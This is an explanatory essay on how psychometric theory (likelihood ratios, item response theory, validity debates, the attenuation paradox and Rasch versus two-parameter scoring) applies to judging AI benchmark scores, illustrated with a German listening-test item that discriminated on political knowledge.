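# AI test answers as evidence of ability: validity, information and construct relevance

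## How a test answer becomes evidence of an ability

Psychometrics is the theory of mental measurement. Psychologists and educators use it to build and score intelligence tests, school examinations, admissions tests and personality questionnaires. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so an examiner has to infer from the marks on an answer sheet what the test-taker knows, or could do on another day with other questions.

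People who evaluate AI systems usually test a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report a score such as 430 correct answers out of 500. Few people are interested in those particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, points out that readers take the score as a statement about a hidden property of the system, such as reasoning or safety, and that this is a much bigger step than predicting the system's score on 500 more questions of the same kind.

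To infer an ability from test answers, psychometricians ask how precisely the answers locate the test-taker on some scale, and whether that scale is the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. The mathematics of testing deals well with the first question, precision, but helps very little with the second, relevance. It is easy to mistake a good answer to the first for an answer to the second.

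An *item* is one question or task together with its scoring rule. A *response* is what the test-taker, human or AI, does on the item, together with the score given for it. The *construct* is the ability or property that the designers want to measure.

### One answer and several hypotheses

*Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 1996) distinguishes data from evidence, following David Schum, a scholar of evidence. A datum is whatever an observer has recorded, such as a system's correct answer to a logic puzzle. It becomes evidence only once someone has established that it makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Interpreting a correct answer therefore starts with specifying the hypothesis, because the same answer can settle one question and reveal little about another.

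Mislevy gives an example from subtraction. A pupil writes that 824 − 157 = 747, when the right answer is 667. If the hypothesis concerns her overall proficiency at subtraction, this counts the same as any other wrong answer. But if it concerns the rules she follows, the answer is quite specific evidence, because a known faulty rule produces exactly 747 and a careless slip would be unlikely to. A pupil following this rule handles the first of two consecutive borrows correctly, but then subtracts the smaller digit from the larger instead of borrowing again. The units give 14 − 7 = 7, the tens give 5 − 1 = 4 where she should have borrowed, and the hundreds give 8 − 1 = 7.

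Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If an able system solves the logic puzzle with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, a correct answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 in favour of "able". Someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the system is able. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, which is 7 to 1 in favour of "weak", so on this item a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

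The ratio of 3 depends on which two hypotheses are compared. Another hypothesis is that the puzzle and its solution were in the system's training data, and that the system reproduces the solution with probability 0.99. Evaluators call the presence of test items or their solutions in training data *contamination*. Between "able" and "contaminated", the correct answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so it is very weak evidence, slightly in favour of contamination. An evaluator who calculated a ratio of 3 did the arithmetic correctly but left out the contamination hypothesis.

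There is a way of writing such reasoning down that makes the omission harder. Mislevy (2003), in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, lays out one correct answer in the form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed for arguments in general. A student called Sue solves a puzzle about placing five parakeets in two cages, a kind of item that the admissions test for American law schools still contained when Mislevy wrote. The claim is that Sue has a high level of analytical reasoning. The data are her correct answer and the logical structure of the puzzle. A generalisation, which Toulmin called a warrant, connects them: students who are high on analytical reasoning tend to do well on puzzles like this. The warrant has backing of its own, in studies that found correlations between scores on such puzzles and college grades, open-ended problem solving and ratings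 of employees' reasoning at work. (Nobody thinks that lawyers spend their days on parakeets. The items were in the test because students who could solve them tended to do better at law school.)

A correct answer supports the claim that a test-taker has the ability unless something else explains the answer. Sue may have guessed, for example, which is rather plausible if the log shows that she spent less than ten seconds on the item. There are more alternative explanations for an AI system's answer, and stranger ones, such as a memorised solution, a bug in the grading script or a tendency to choose option A whatever the question.

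One answer with a likelihood ratio of 3 is weak evidence, so testers use many items. Five correct answers on five such items would give a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, but only if the responses are independent under each hypothesis. For example, if a system is known to have the ability, its success on one puzzle must not change the probability that it solves the next. Psychometricians call this *local independence*. Five rewordings of a single puzzle violate it badly, because a system that gets one right will probably get them all right. The five answers together therefore provide little more evidence than one.

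### How far a response narrows the estimate

Real test-takers do not come in two kinds, able and weak. *Item response theory*, or IRT, replaces the two hypotheses with a continuous scale. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct response from the test-taker's position on the scale, written θ (theta), and from the properties of the item. The position θ is the *latent trait*: a quantity that nobody observes and that the analyst infers, by means of the model, from the pattern of right and wrong responses. In the two-parameter model the probability of a correct response is

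P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's *difficulty*. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so the difficulty is the trait level at which test-takers succeed half the time. The parameter a is the *discrimination*, which sets how steeply P rises with θ. When b = 0, raising θ from 0 to 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% if a = 1, and to 88% if a = 2. Models for multiple-choice tests often add a third parameter for guessing, and then b no longer marks the 50% point.

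Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying θ and b by some factor and dividing a by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts usually set the scale so that the test-takers' traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model at θ = 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the average of the models the analyst included.

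How much does a response narrow the estimate of θ? Let x be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of θ is x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ works out at a(x − P). If this slope is almost sure to be close to zero, the response cannot be expected to push the estimate anywhere. The expected value of the squared slope is the Fisher information, which in testing goes by the name of *item information*:

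I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, where P is one half, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. So an item is most informative about test-takers who have an even chance of getting it right. Given local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated trait is 1 over the square root of the total. (Strictly this is an approximation that gets better as the test gets longer.)

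It is tempting to think that an item with a strong relation to the trait must be an informative one. It need not be. Here are two invented items at two trait levels:

| Item | a | b | P at θ = 2 | Information at θ = 2 | P at θ = −3 | Information at θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and easy | 2 | −3 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flat and hard | 0.8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

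At θ = 2 the steep item gives almost no information, even though its discrimination is two and a half times that of the flat item. A test-taker at that level fails it about once in 22,000 attempts, so the examiner can almost always predict the response. It would take nearly 900 such items to match the information from one flat item. At θ = −3, however, the steep item carries almost ninety times as much information as the flat one. Likelihood ratios show the same pattern. A correct answer to the flat item is about 1.6 times as likely if θ is 2 as it is if θ is 1, while the ratio for the steep item is only 1.0003.

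For a test-taker at θ = 2, 25 flat items give a total information of 4 and a standard error of 0.5, and 100 flat items reduce the standard error to 0.25. For 100 steep items, the formula gives a standard error of more than 7, on a scale whose standard deviation is 1. A benchmark on which all the leading systems score close to 100% has roughly the same problem as the steep items. It may once have separated systems very well, and it would still separate weak ones.

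Information is defined for an item at a particular trait level. *Reliability*, an older and coarser notion, is how consistent scores are over repetitions, or over comparable sets of items, for a whole group of test-takers. Classical test theory, the framework that preceded IRT, works with a "true score", the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test. People remember their earlier answers, so the theory relies on a thought experiment. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom recalls a lecturer who introduced the theory by announcing that he was going to brainwash people between testing occasions. AI systems are easier to measure than people in this one respect, because an evaluator can run the same item on a language model a hundred times, each in a fresh session that retains nothing of the last one.

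### Whether the trait is the construct

These formulas contain no term for reasoning or coding. The analyst finds the values of θ that best account for the pattern of responses, so θ represents whatever mostly separates the test-takers. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark that produces nearly the same rankings each time it is run and passes every check of internal consistency. But its developers copied the items from a well-known website of programming tutorials, and the top-ranked models are the ones that had this website in their training data. An IRT analysis of such a benchmark could well return high discriminations and small standard errors, and θ would then precisely measure exposure to the website.

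*Construct relevance* is the extent to which differences in responses come from differences in the intended construct. It is close to zero in the tutorial example. Its opposite, *construct-irrelevant variance*, is systematic differences in scores that have some other cause. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two forms of it. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail because of it. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension test. Contamination is a nearly pure case of irrelevant easiness. A contaminated item can have high discrimination even though it separates test-takers by the wrong trait.

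More items do not help. The Stanford chapter shows why with a small equation, which with slightly changed letters runs

Y = λC + γN + z

An item score can be modeled as Y = λC + γN + z, where Y is a system's score on the item, C is its level of the construct, and N is its level of some nuisance, such as exposure to the source website. The weights λ and γ give the strength of each influence on that item, and z is the effect specific to that item and system. Averaging over many items cancels out the z terms but leaves the nuisance term, which shifts scores on many items in the same direction. If two systems have equal C, their exposures differ by one unit, and γ averages 0.3, the expected gap between their average scores is 0.3 whether the test has ten items or ten thousand. The longer test gives much narrower error bars around that gap.

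If evaluators can observe the nuisance, they can often remove it. For example, many language models favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions, and shuffling the options breaks the link between position and correctness. An unobserved nuisance is much harder to deal with, because evaluators cannot separate N from C using one benchmark alone.

Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". It is contentious because the answer depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American teachers' council that wrote standards for "mathematical power" counted it as part of what it wanted to measure. Similar disagreement is likely over AI systems. If a model loses points for ignoring a formatting instruction, the lower score is weak evidence about its reasoning but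 stronger evidence about its usefulness as an assistant.

A test can also fail by being too narrow. The testing standards of the American Psychological Association (APA) and two partner bodies call this *construct underrepresentation*. The test misses important aspects of the construct, so its scores have a narrower meaning than its name suggests. For example, a benchmark of "coding ability" that consists entirely of completing Python functions leaves out debugging, system design and code review. This failure is especially hard to find with statistics because missing items produce no responses to analyse. Someone who knows the field has to check the items for gaps.

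In Toulmin's scheme, both failures belong after the "unless". Testing these rival explanations usually requires data from outside the test, traditionally its relations with other tests. Measures of the same construct should agree strongly (*convergent validity*), and measures of different constructs should agree less (*discriminant validity*). If a reasoning benchmark correlates as highly with a test of memorisation as with another reasoning benchmark, at least one label is wrong. Comparisons between groups of test-takers also require *measurement invariance*, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in each group.

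### What makes a test valid

Psychologists call a test's relevance to what it is meant to measure its *validity*, and they have disagreed for decades about what the term means. The oldest definition, which Kelley gave in 1927 and many textbooks still use, is that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. For some time testers interpreted this as prediction, so a test was valid for anything its scores correlated with. This had two problems. A test can predict something it isn't meant to measure, as an IQ test may predict college grades. And the outcome used as the criterion needs validating too, against another criterion, and so on without end. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl proposed *construct validity* for cases, such as anxiety, where no good criterion exists. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observations,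 and testers check whether the scores behave as the network predicts.

Messick developed this into the view that still dominates. He treats validity as a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test. It is an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. Validity comes in degrees, can change as evidence comes in, and covers the social consequences of testing. However, he does not count every bad consequence against a test. A group's low scores are a measurement problem if they result from a fault in the test, but a social policy problem if they are accurate.

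Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* turns this view into a procedure. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, which applies the procedure to medical questionnaires, describes two steps. The first is to state all the inferences that lead from the observed scores to the final decision, and the second is to evaluate the evidence for them. The evidence needed depends on the inferences. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of twenty items on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who uses them to grade a course needs to show little more than that the items match what the course taught, but she needs much more evidence to interpret the same scores as a sign of statistical aptitude.

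Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement outcomes. Under this definition, validity does not depend on evidence. A test may meet both conditions before anyone has shown that it does, or fail them despite many supportive studies. They call the process of finding out *validation*, and separate it strictly from validity, just as verification is separate from truth.

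*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) defined a test as valid for an attribute when the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true, but what "measure" means depends on the theory of measurement. On the strictest theory, measuring means mapping observed relations between people onto numbers, and IQ tests measure nothing, since two people with quite different patterns of answers can receive the same IQ. In classical test theory, the construct can be equated with the true score, which makes every test valid by definition, but only for its own true score. Similarly, if someone defines "coding ability" as expected performance on a certain benchmark, the benchmark measures it by definition, but nothing follows about any other task. In a latent variable model such as item response theory (IRT) with a single trait, "measure" means that expected scores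 rise with the trait and, once the trait is fixed, depend systematically on nothing else. The paper concluded that the meaning of validity was partly a matter of choice. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in the preface to his thesis and pointed to the causal account instead.

One complaint against Messick is that his notion of validity is redundant. *Validity and Truth* argues that if the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" is valid exactly when it is true, then psychologists have two words for one idea. If validity means the weight of the evidence instead, the consequences are odd, as Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) show in *The end of construct validity* with the example of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. While the evidence seemed to favour phlogiston, an interpretation of some measurement as the amount of phlogiston would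 have counted as valid. It stopped being valid when chemists refuted the theory, although neither the instrument nor the world had changed. A third complaint concerns research practice. The 2004 paper argues that a validity study should trace the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than correlate test scores with other scores. The network of relations is also too easy to revise. As the review *Primacy of theory?* describes the procedure, researchers can adjust the network when results do not match it.

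Defenders of the evidence-based account can answer much of this. Hathcoat quotes Messick describing constructs as imperfect attempts to capture traits that exist independently of the attempt, though Messick warned that some useful constructs correspond to nothing real. A defender can also accept the phlogiston result, since "valid" could mean justified by the available evidence, just as a jury may rightly convict on the evidence before it and still be wrong. Borsboom had also called construct validity a black hole from which nothing escapes. Kane replied that this overstates the case, but conceded that discussions which lump every issue together have discouraged people from validating anything. His remedy is to spell out the particular inferences and evaluate those.

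Critics object that the causal definition of validity leaves out most of what people do with tests. Shepard (2016) argues that designers always build a test for some purpose, so validation has to address particular uses. An admissions office, for example, wants to know whether a test helps it choose students, which the causal definition does not count as a question about validity. Borsboom and his co-authors would agree, and they do not see this as a defect. They consider usefulness and fairness important, but separate from validity.

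The more serious objection, to my mind the one with real force, is about proof.

The harder objection is that it is unclear how anyone would establish that an attribute exists and causes the scores. Hathcoat notes that finding a latent variable model that fits the data does not establish this, because models with quite different causal structures can fit the same data equally well. Borsboom proposes starting with a theory of how people produce responses and building the test from it. In his example, children judge whether a balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies that children use at different stages, so they can write items that a child using a particular strategy should fail, such as comparing the weights but ignoring their distance from the middle. They can then check whether children fall into the predicted patterns. This is convincing where such a theory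 exists, but often none does, and Borsboom (2006) himself lists the lack of sufficiently strong psychological theories among the obstacles to better measurement.

For some purposes the dispute makes no practical difference. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a system that scores well on a coding benchmark will also fix bugs in the firm's own software. Kane would have the firm state that prediction and test it. Borsboom would call the benchmark result a useful predictor and say that nobody had yet raised the question of validity. The firm would run the same trial either way. The accounts differ over a claim such as "this system reasons better than that one". On the causal account, the claim requires that the systems differ in a real attribute, reasoning, and that this difference produces the difference in scores. Even many consistent correlations may not establish this, since two benchmarks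 can correlate because the same contaminated data raised the scores on both. The Stanford chapter uses the causal standard to define validity and Messick's gathering of evidence as its method, which seems sensible. Kane's procedure can accommodate the causal standard too, because an evaluator can include the causal claim in the chain of inferences and would then have to defend it.

AI evaluation also allows a kind of evidence that psychologists can rarely get, because developers can retrain a model and check whether its scores change as expected. In his thesis, Borsboom considers what the strongest possible evidence for a test would be, and imagines shifting a Mr Brown's attitude to the United Nations just enough to move his true score on one questionnaire item from 0.90 to 0.92, which nobody can do. The Stanford chapter treats changes to an AI system's training data, training objective and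 fine-tuning as experiments on the causes of a construct. If a change raises the system's reasoning ability and everything else stays constant, scores on a valid reasoning benchmark should go up. Holding everything else constant is difficult, and the chapter acknowledges that such clean interventions are rare. For example, training a system on more mathematics problems may improve its reasoning, but it also makes the system more familiar with how mathematics benchmarks word their questions.

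## A German listening question that separated students for the wrong reason

In the 1980s, at the Dutch National Institute for Educational Measurement, John de Jong wrote tests of how well Dutch students understood spoken English, French and German. Each item used a recording of native speakers, for example from German radio. He gave each test to Dutch students and to native speakers of the same age, and analysed the responses with the *Rasch model*. This is the two-parameter model with a single discrimination shared by all items, so an item that is much steeper or flatter than the rest shows up as a poor fit.

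In 1987 de Jong showed two of these analyses to the psychometrician Geoff Masters. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) describes an item from each. In one test, an item discriminated much less than the others. De Jong checked the recording and found that the speaker contradicted himself, so even native speakers had trouble working out what he meant. Good listeners had little advantage on such an item, and de Jong deleted it.

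In the other test, an item discriminated unusually well. The native speakers, who did better on the whole test, did even better on this item. A listening item should favor native speakers because they understand the language better, but this one also favored them for their background knowledge. The recording was a conversation about German politics, which German teenagers knew something about from ordinary life and Dutch teenagers mostly did not. A listener who knows what the parties stand for can fill in a half-heard sentence. De Jong deleted this item too, because it put the Dutch students at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with their German.

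The evidence for this explanation is weak. De Jong inferred the cause by inspecting the item, and Masters reports no figures or further tests. One could have tested the explanation by playing the same conversation in Dutch to Dutch students. If they still did badly, their German could not be the reason. The explanation is still plausible, and the item is a useful example of something that certainly can happen.

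Someone could also accept the explanation but object to deleting the item. Following German radio the way Germans do takes some knowledge of Germany, so if the examiner wants to know whether a student could do that, political knowledge is part of the construct and the item is fine. Political knowledge is irrelevant only if the construct is knowledge of the language, which is how de Jong and Masters understood it.

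Masters makes the general argument in *Item discrimination: when more is worse* (1988) that high discrimination can be a symptom of an item that gives able people an advantage beyond their ability. He counts this as a form of item bias and suggests the advantage may come from opportunity to learn, opportunity to answer or test-wiseness. For example, if weaker students tend to run out of time, the last items on the test will separate strong from weak sharply, whatever those items are about.

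Items can also discriminate too strongly without involving a second ability. A list printed with Masters's 1987 note includes items that combine two items in one ("Add 2 and 6 then subtract 3"), items whose answer another item gives away, and survey questions starting with "Overall", which summarise the questions before them. These items violate local independence. The politics item has a different problem, and a little algebra shows how it arises.

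### How an impure item gets a steep slope

Let θ be the trait the examiner wants to measure, here knowledge of German, and let η (eta) be an unwanted trait, here knowledge of German politics. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the test-takers, and their correlation is ρ. Suppose a test-taker answers the item correctly whenever

a₁θ + a₂η + e > d

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two traits, d is a threshold, and e is random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. This is the *normal-ogive model*, an older relative of the logistic model with a curve of almost the same shape.

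The analyst does not know about η and plots the chance of success against θ alone. Among people with the same θ, political knowledge averages ρθ and varies around that average with variance 1 − ρ². So η can be split into ρθ + u, where u is the part of political knowledge that knowledge of German does not predict. Substituting this gives

(a₁ + a₂ρ)θ + a₂u + e > d

The analyst sees a₂u + e as noise, and its variance is 1 + a₂²(1 − ρ²). Dividing by the standard deviation of the noise puts the item back on the usual scale, and the apparent slope on θ is

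(a₁ + a₂ρ) / √(1 + a₂²(1 − ρ²))

The unwanted trait has two opposite effects. It adds a₂ρ to the numerator, because people with high θ tend to have high η. It also adds noise to the denominator, because the two traits are not identical. When ρ is large, the first effect is larger. *A General Approach for Estimating Projective IRT Models* (Chalmers, Falk and Reise, 2026) gives a corresponding approximation for logistic items that multiplies a₂² by about 0.35, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.

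Compare a pure item with weights (1, 0) to an impure one with weights (0.2, 2), which depends ten times as much on politics as on German. The pure item has a slope of 1 whatever the correlation. For the impure item it depends on ρ. Information at an item's own difficulty is proportional to the square of its slope, so the last column follows from the middle one:

| Correlation ρ | Apparent slope of the impure item | Information relative to the pure item |
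|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 2.27 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

At ρ = 0.9, the item that is nearly all politics looks more than twice as informative about German as the item that is all German, because it measures the wrong trait very precisely and that trait strongly predicts German ability. Even with a₁ = 0, so that knowing German has no direct effect on the answer, the slope would be 1.36 and the information 1.8 times that of the pure item. This requires a large a₂, since an item with weights (0, 1) has a slope of only 0.83 at the same ρ.

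In a sense the information is genuine. If all you know about a teenager is that she answered the politics item correctly and comes from a population where ρ is 0.9, you should raise your estimate of her German by more than a pure item would justify. But this inference is unreliable for individuals who don't follow the trend. With d = 0, a student with average German (θ = 0) whose political knowledge is one standard deviation above average answers the impure item correctly 98% of the time, compared with 50% for one with average political knowledge and 2% for one a standard deviation below. Raising θ from −1 to 1 while holding political knowledge at the average only raises the chance from 42% to 58%.

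Adding more items of this kind doesn't help much, because they all share the same nuisance factor. Putting the apparent slope of 1.51 into the information formula for 100 such items, all of difficulty 0, gives a standard error of about 0.08 for a student at θ = 0. But the responses depend on the student only through the mixture 0.2θ + 2η. Even an unlimited number of items would determine only the value of that mixture, and among students with the same value, θ still has a standard deviation of 0.40. The formula's standard error is too small because the items are not locally independent given θ, since a student who knows the politics behind one item probably knows it behind the others.

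### Information depends on who takes the test

The item's wording is the same in every row of the table. Only the correlation between the traits changes, and that correlation is a property of the people who take the test. A discrimination of 1.5 therefore describes the item and a population together.

De Jong's sample combined Dutch students and Germans, which can create such a correlation by itself. Suppose that knowledge of German and knowledge of German politics are unrelated within each group. If the groups are equally large and equally spread out, and the Germans are ahead on both by six times the standard deviation within each group, the correlation in the pooled sample is 0.9. With a lead of two standard deviations, it is 0.5. The slope formula is only a rough guide here because a mixture of two groups isn't normally distributed. Among the Dutch students alone, whom the institute wanted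 to measure, the correlation is zero, and the item provides very little information about who knows more German.

De Jong could have checked this with the responses he already had by refitting the item on the Dutch students alone. The item should stay steep if it measures German and flatten if it measures knowledge of German politics. The check fails, though, if the Dutch students who are good at German also follow German politics. A similar check can fail for a benchmark that ranks AI models by a trait its designers did not intend, because models that are better at one thing are often better at others.

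### More reliable and less valid

The politics item discriminated strongly, but on the wrong trait. High discrimination can also do harm when every item measures only the right trait. This surprised psychometricians because, in classical test theory, random error weakens (attenuates) a test's correlation with everything else. A more reliable test should therefore be more valid, in the narrow sense that its scores correlate more highly with the trait. Harold Gulliksen noticed in 1945 that this could fail, and Jane Loevinger named the failure the *attenuation paradox* in 1954.

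Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, analysed a test whose items all have the same difficulty and slope, taken by people whose trait follows a normal distribution. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes the extreme case from Tucker's paper. If the items were perfectly reliable, everyone would score either zero or full marks, because anyone who passed one item would pass them all. A test of 100 items would then only separate people into two groups, which a single item could do just as well, and would reveal nothing about differences within either group.

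With Tucker's assumptions the intermediate cases can be calculated too. These are the values for 100 items that half the test-takers answer correctly:

| Slope of each item | Correlation between two items | Reliability of the score | Correlation of the score with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.996 | 0.895 |
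| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.798 |

As the correlation between items increases, reliability keeps rising, while the correlation with the trait peaks and then falls. Tucker found that for a 100-item test, the peak comes when the correlation between items is below 0.3.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, thought the paradox should not worry test designers very much. He argued that the ordinary correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, whereas the relation between test scores and the trait is curved. With a coefficient that allows for the curve, the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range. He also complained that people had a "greatly magnified notion" of how often it occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. The table supports him to some extent, since the correlation with the trait hardly changes between slopes of 0.5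 and 1 and drops substantially only for much steeper items. Tucker had been cautious as well. Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, quotes his advice that "it is safer for the reliabilities to be too high". In Tucker's set-up, halving the slope from 0.7 lowers the correlation with the trait to 0.938, while doubling it lowers the correlation only to 0.951.

More fundamentally, Lord argued that a single validity coefficient for a whole group averages over differences in how well the test discriminates for particular decisions about particular examinees, which is what matters. If a school only wants to know who is above a pass mark, 100 very steep items exactly at the pass mark are excellent, even though they reveal nothing else. If it wants to rank everybody, it should spread the difficulties out. A hundred perfectly steep items with difficulties one percentile apart would locate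 each student to within about a percentile. So the paradox comes from steep items that all have the same difficulty, and varying their difficulty removes most of it.

It would not remove the problem with the politics item, so it helps to keep the two separate. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* discusses a third conflict, which people sometimes confuse with both and which arises when a questionnaire is meant to predict an outside outcome. Items that correlate highly with each other are good for measuring one trait, but for prediction it is better if each item adds something the others lack.

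Test designers still often select items by how well they agree with the rest of the test. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* describes a focus on internal consistency in building psychological scales, and cites a review which found that researchers often reported a coefficient of internal consistency as their only psychometric evidence. Judged by internal consistency, de Jong's politics item was one of his best, because it correlated strongly with the total score.

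### Weight the steep items or distrust them

Test theorists disagree about how to treat items that discriminate much better than others. One tradition, which follows Allan Birnbaum's work on the two-parameter model, gives those items more weight. The Rasch school, which follows Georg Rasch, gives all items the same weight and treats those that discriminate very strongly as suspect.

The case for weighting comes straight out of the likelihood. For a single item, the slope of the log-likelihood is a(x − P). Adding this up over all items and setting the total to zero gives the best estimate of θ:

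Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

The right-hand side rises with θ and is the same function for everyone who takes the test. So the estimate depends on a student's responses only through the left-hand side, the sum of the discriminations of the items she got right. This weighted sum is a *sufficient statistic* for θ in the two-parameter model, meaning that it contains everything the responses can reveal about θ, while in the Rasch model the number of correct answers is sufficient (Robitzsch, 2022, *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*). Under the two-parameter model, a student who solves one item with a discrimination of 2 therefore ranks above a student who solves two items with discriminations of 1 and 0.5.

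If test-takers can guess, the best weight also depends on θ. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) gives the weight for the three-parameter model as a(P − c) / (P(1 − c)), where c is the chance of guessing correctly. This agrees with Birnbaum's weight. With c = 0.25, the weight is 0.96a for a student with a 90% chance of answering the item correctly, but only 0.22a for a student with a 30% chance, because a correct answer from the weaker student is probably a lucky guess.

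If the model is true, discarding the weights loses information. *Psychometric Tests* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model, in which optimally weighted scores are at least as reliable as plain sums. Real items do differ in discrimination. Robitzsch fitted eleven models to data from PISA 2009, the international comparison of school students, and found that the largest improvement in fit came from moving beyond models with one parameter per item. *Using Item Response Theory Models in Scaling Severity Scores in Alcohol Research*, a tutorial, explains that the two-parameter model is widely used because many items in practice do not meet the strict assumptions of the Rasch model.

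All of this assumes that a steep slope reflects the trait the test is meant to measure. If de Jong had used Birnbaum's scoring on a test of pure items with slopes of 1, and the politics item had the weights in the example above, a correct answer to the politics item would have counted roughly one and a half times as much as a correct answer to a pure German item. Masters warned that weighting items by their discrimination may compound the disturbance in this way.

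The Rasch school's main reason for equal discriminations is *specific objectivity*. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains this as the requirement that a comparison between two students should not depend on which items they answered, and that a comparison between two items should not depend on which students answered them. In the Rasch model, the difference between two students' log-odds of success is θ₁ − θ₂ (times a constant) on every item. In the two-parameter model it is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which varies with the item's discrimination, a.

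The same goes for comparing items. Take two items of difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A student at θ = 1 solves the first 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. For a student at θ = −1, the rates are 12% and 38%, so the first item is easier for the stronger student and harder for the weaker one. Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of the Rasch model (and the recipient of Masters's note), objected that crossing curves like these blur the construct. He wanted the order of difficulty to be the same for everyone, so that being further along the scale would mean being able to do harder things.

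A defender of the two-parameter model can reply that if the items' curves cross in the data, fitting a model in which they can't cross doesn't change that. The Rasch school's answer is to change the test by rewriting or deleting items until the model fits. This is reasonable for someone who is building a test and has plenty of items, but less attractive for someone who has to score a finished test or who suspects that the deleted items covered something important.

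The fairness of two-parameter scoring is also disputed. *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues, 2018) examines the results of 63,498 students who took the same 75-item form of the 2016 mathematics test for admission to Chilean universities. It proposes that a student who answers at least as many items correctly as another student, and harder ones, should never get a lower score. Under two-parameter scoring, 97.7% of the students ranked above at least one person who had done better than them in this sense. One student with 50 correct answers ranked above 231 others who also had 50 correct answers, but on harder items. Some students ranked below others despite having up to twelve more correct answers.

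The 97.7% sounds worse than it is, because each student was compared with more than 63,000 others and needed only one such pair to be counted. In the score groups that Lacourly and colleagues tabulate, the average gap in estimated ability was between 0.10 and 0.16 on a scale from −2.53 to 4.23, though the largest gap was 0.85. Their principle is also questionable. All the students faced the same 75 items, so a student who solved harder items but had the same total as another must have failed easier ones, and it isn't obvious that this deserves a higher score. The Rasch model would give the two students the same score. A difference of twelve correct answers is harder to justify, because an admissions office would struggle to explain to an applicant that, because of which problems she solved, she scored lower than someone who solved twelve fewer.

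A related argument is that test designers decide what should count. If experts decide that a fifth of a mathematics test should be geometry, then using a model that gives geometry items small weights overrides their decision. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* argues that equal weights could fit the test's framework better than weights that come from the data, so the choice of model is not purely empirical. Robitzsch goes further and considers the Rasch model more valid for such surveys because it weights items equally, even though it fits the data worse. The choice makes little difference to averages over large groups. Across his eleven models, a country's mean reading score varied by 2.4 points on average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. The choice mattered more for the spread of a country's scores.

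Some people in this debate hold positions in between. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, point out that people with higher sums tend to have higher values of the latent trait in many common models, including some where the plain sum isn't sufficient. If the purpose is only to rank people, the plain sum is often enough. According to *Item discrimination or slope estimation*, in the manual for the Rasch software Winsteps, very steep items don't degrade the measurement itself, and only make the standard errors too small and the reliabilities too high. But the manual adds that such items are usually malfunctioning in some way.

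The Rasch school seems right that an unusually steep item should be checked, and checking takes little effort. Deleting it automatically would be a mistake, since some items are steep because they are well written. Checking only steep items would also miss some impure ones. In the table for the impure item, at a correlation of 0.74, the item that is nearly all politics has a slope of 1.00, the same as a pure item, so neither a Rasch analysis nor a two-parameter analysis would pick it out by its slope. If every item on the test were about German politics, the Rasch model could fit all of them very well, because no item would be steeper than the others. To find such items, an examiner has to read them, as de Jong did, or try them on people who are strong in one trait and weak in the other, such as Dutch students who follow German politics in Dutch newspapers but speak little German.

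## Shorter benchmarks built from the most informative questions

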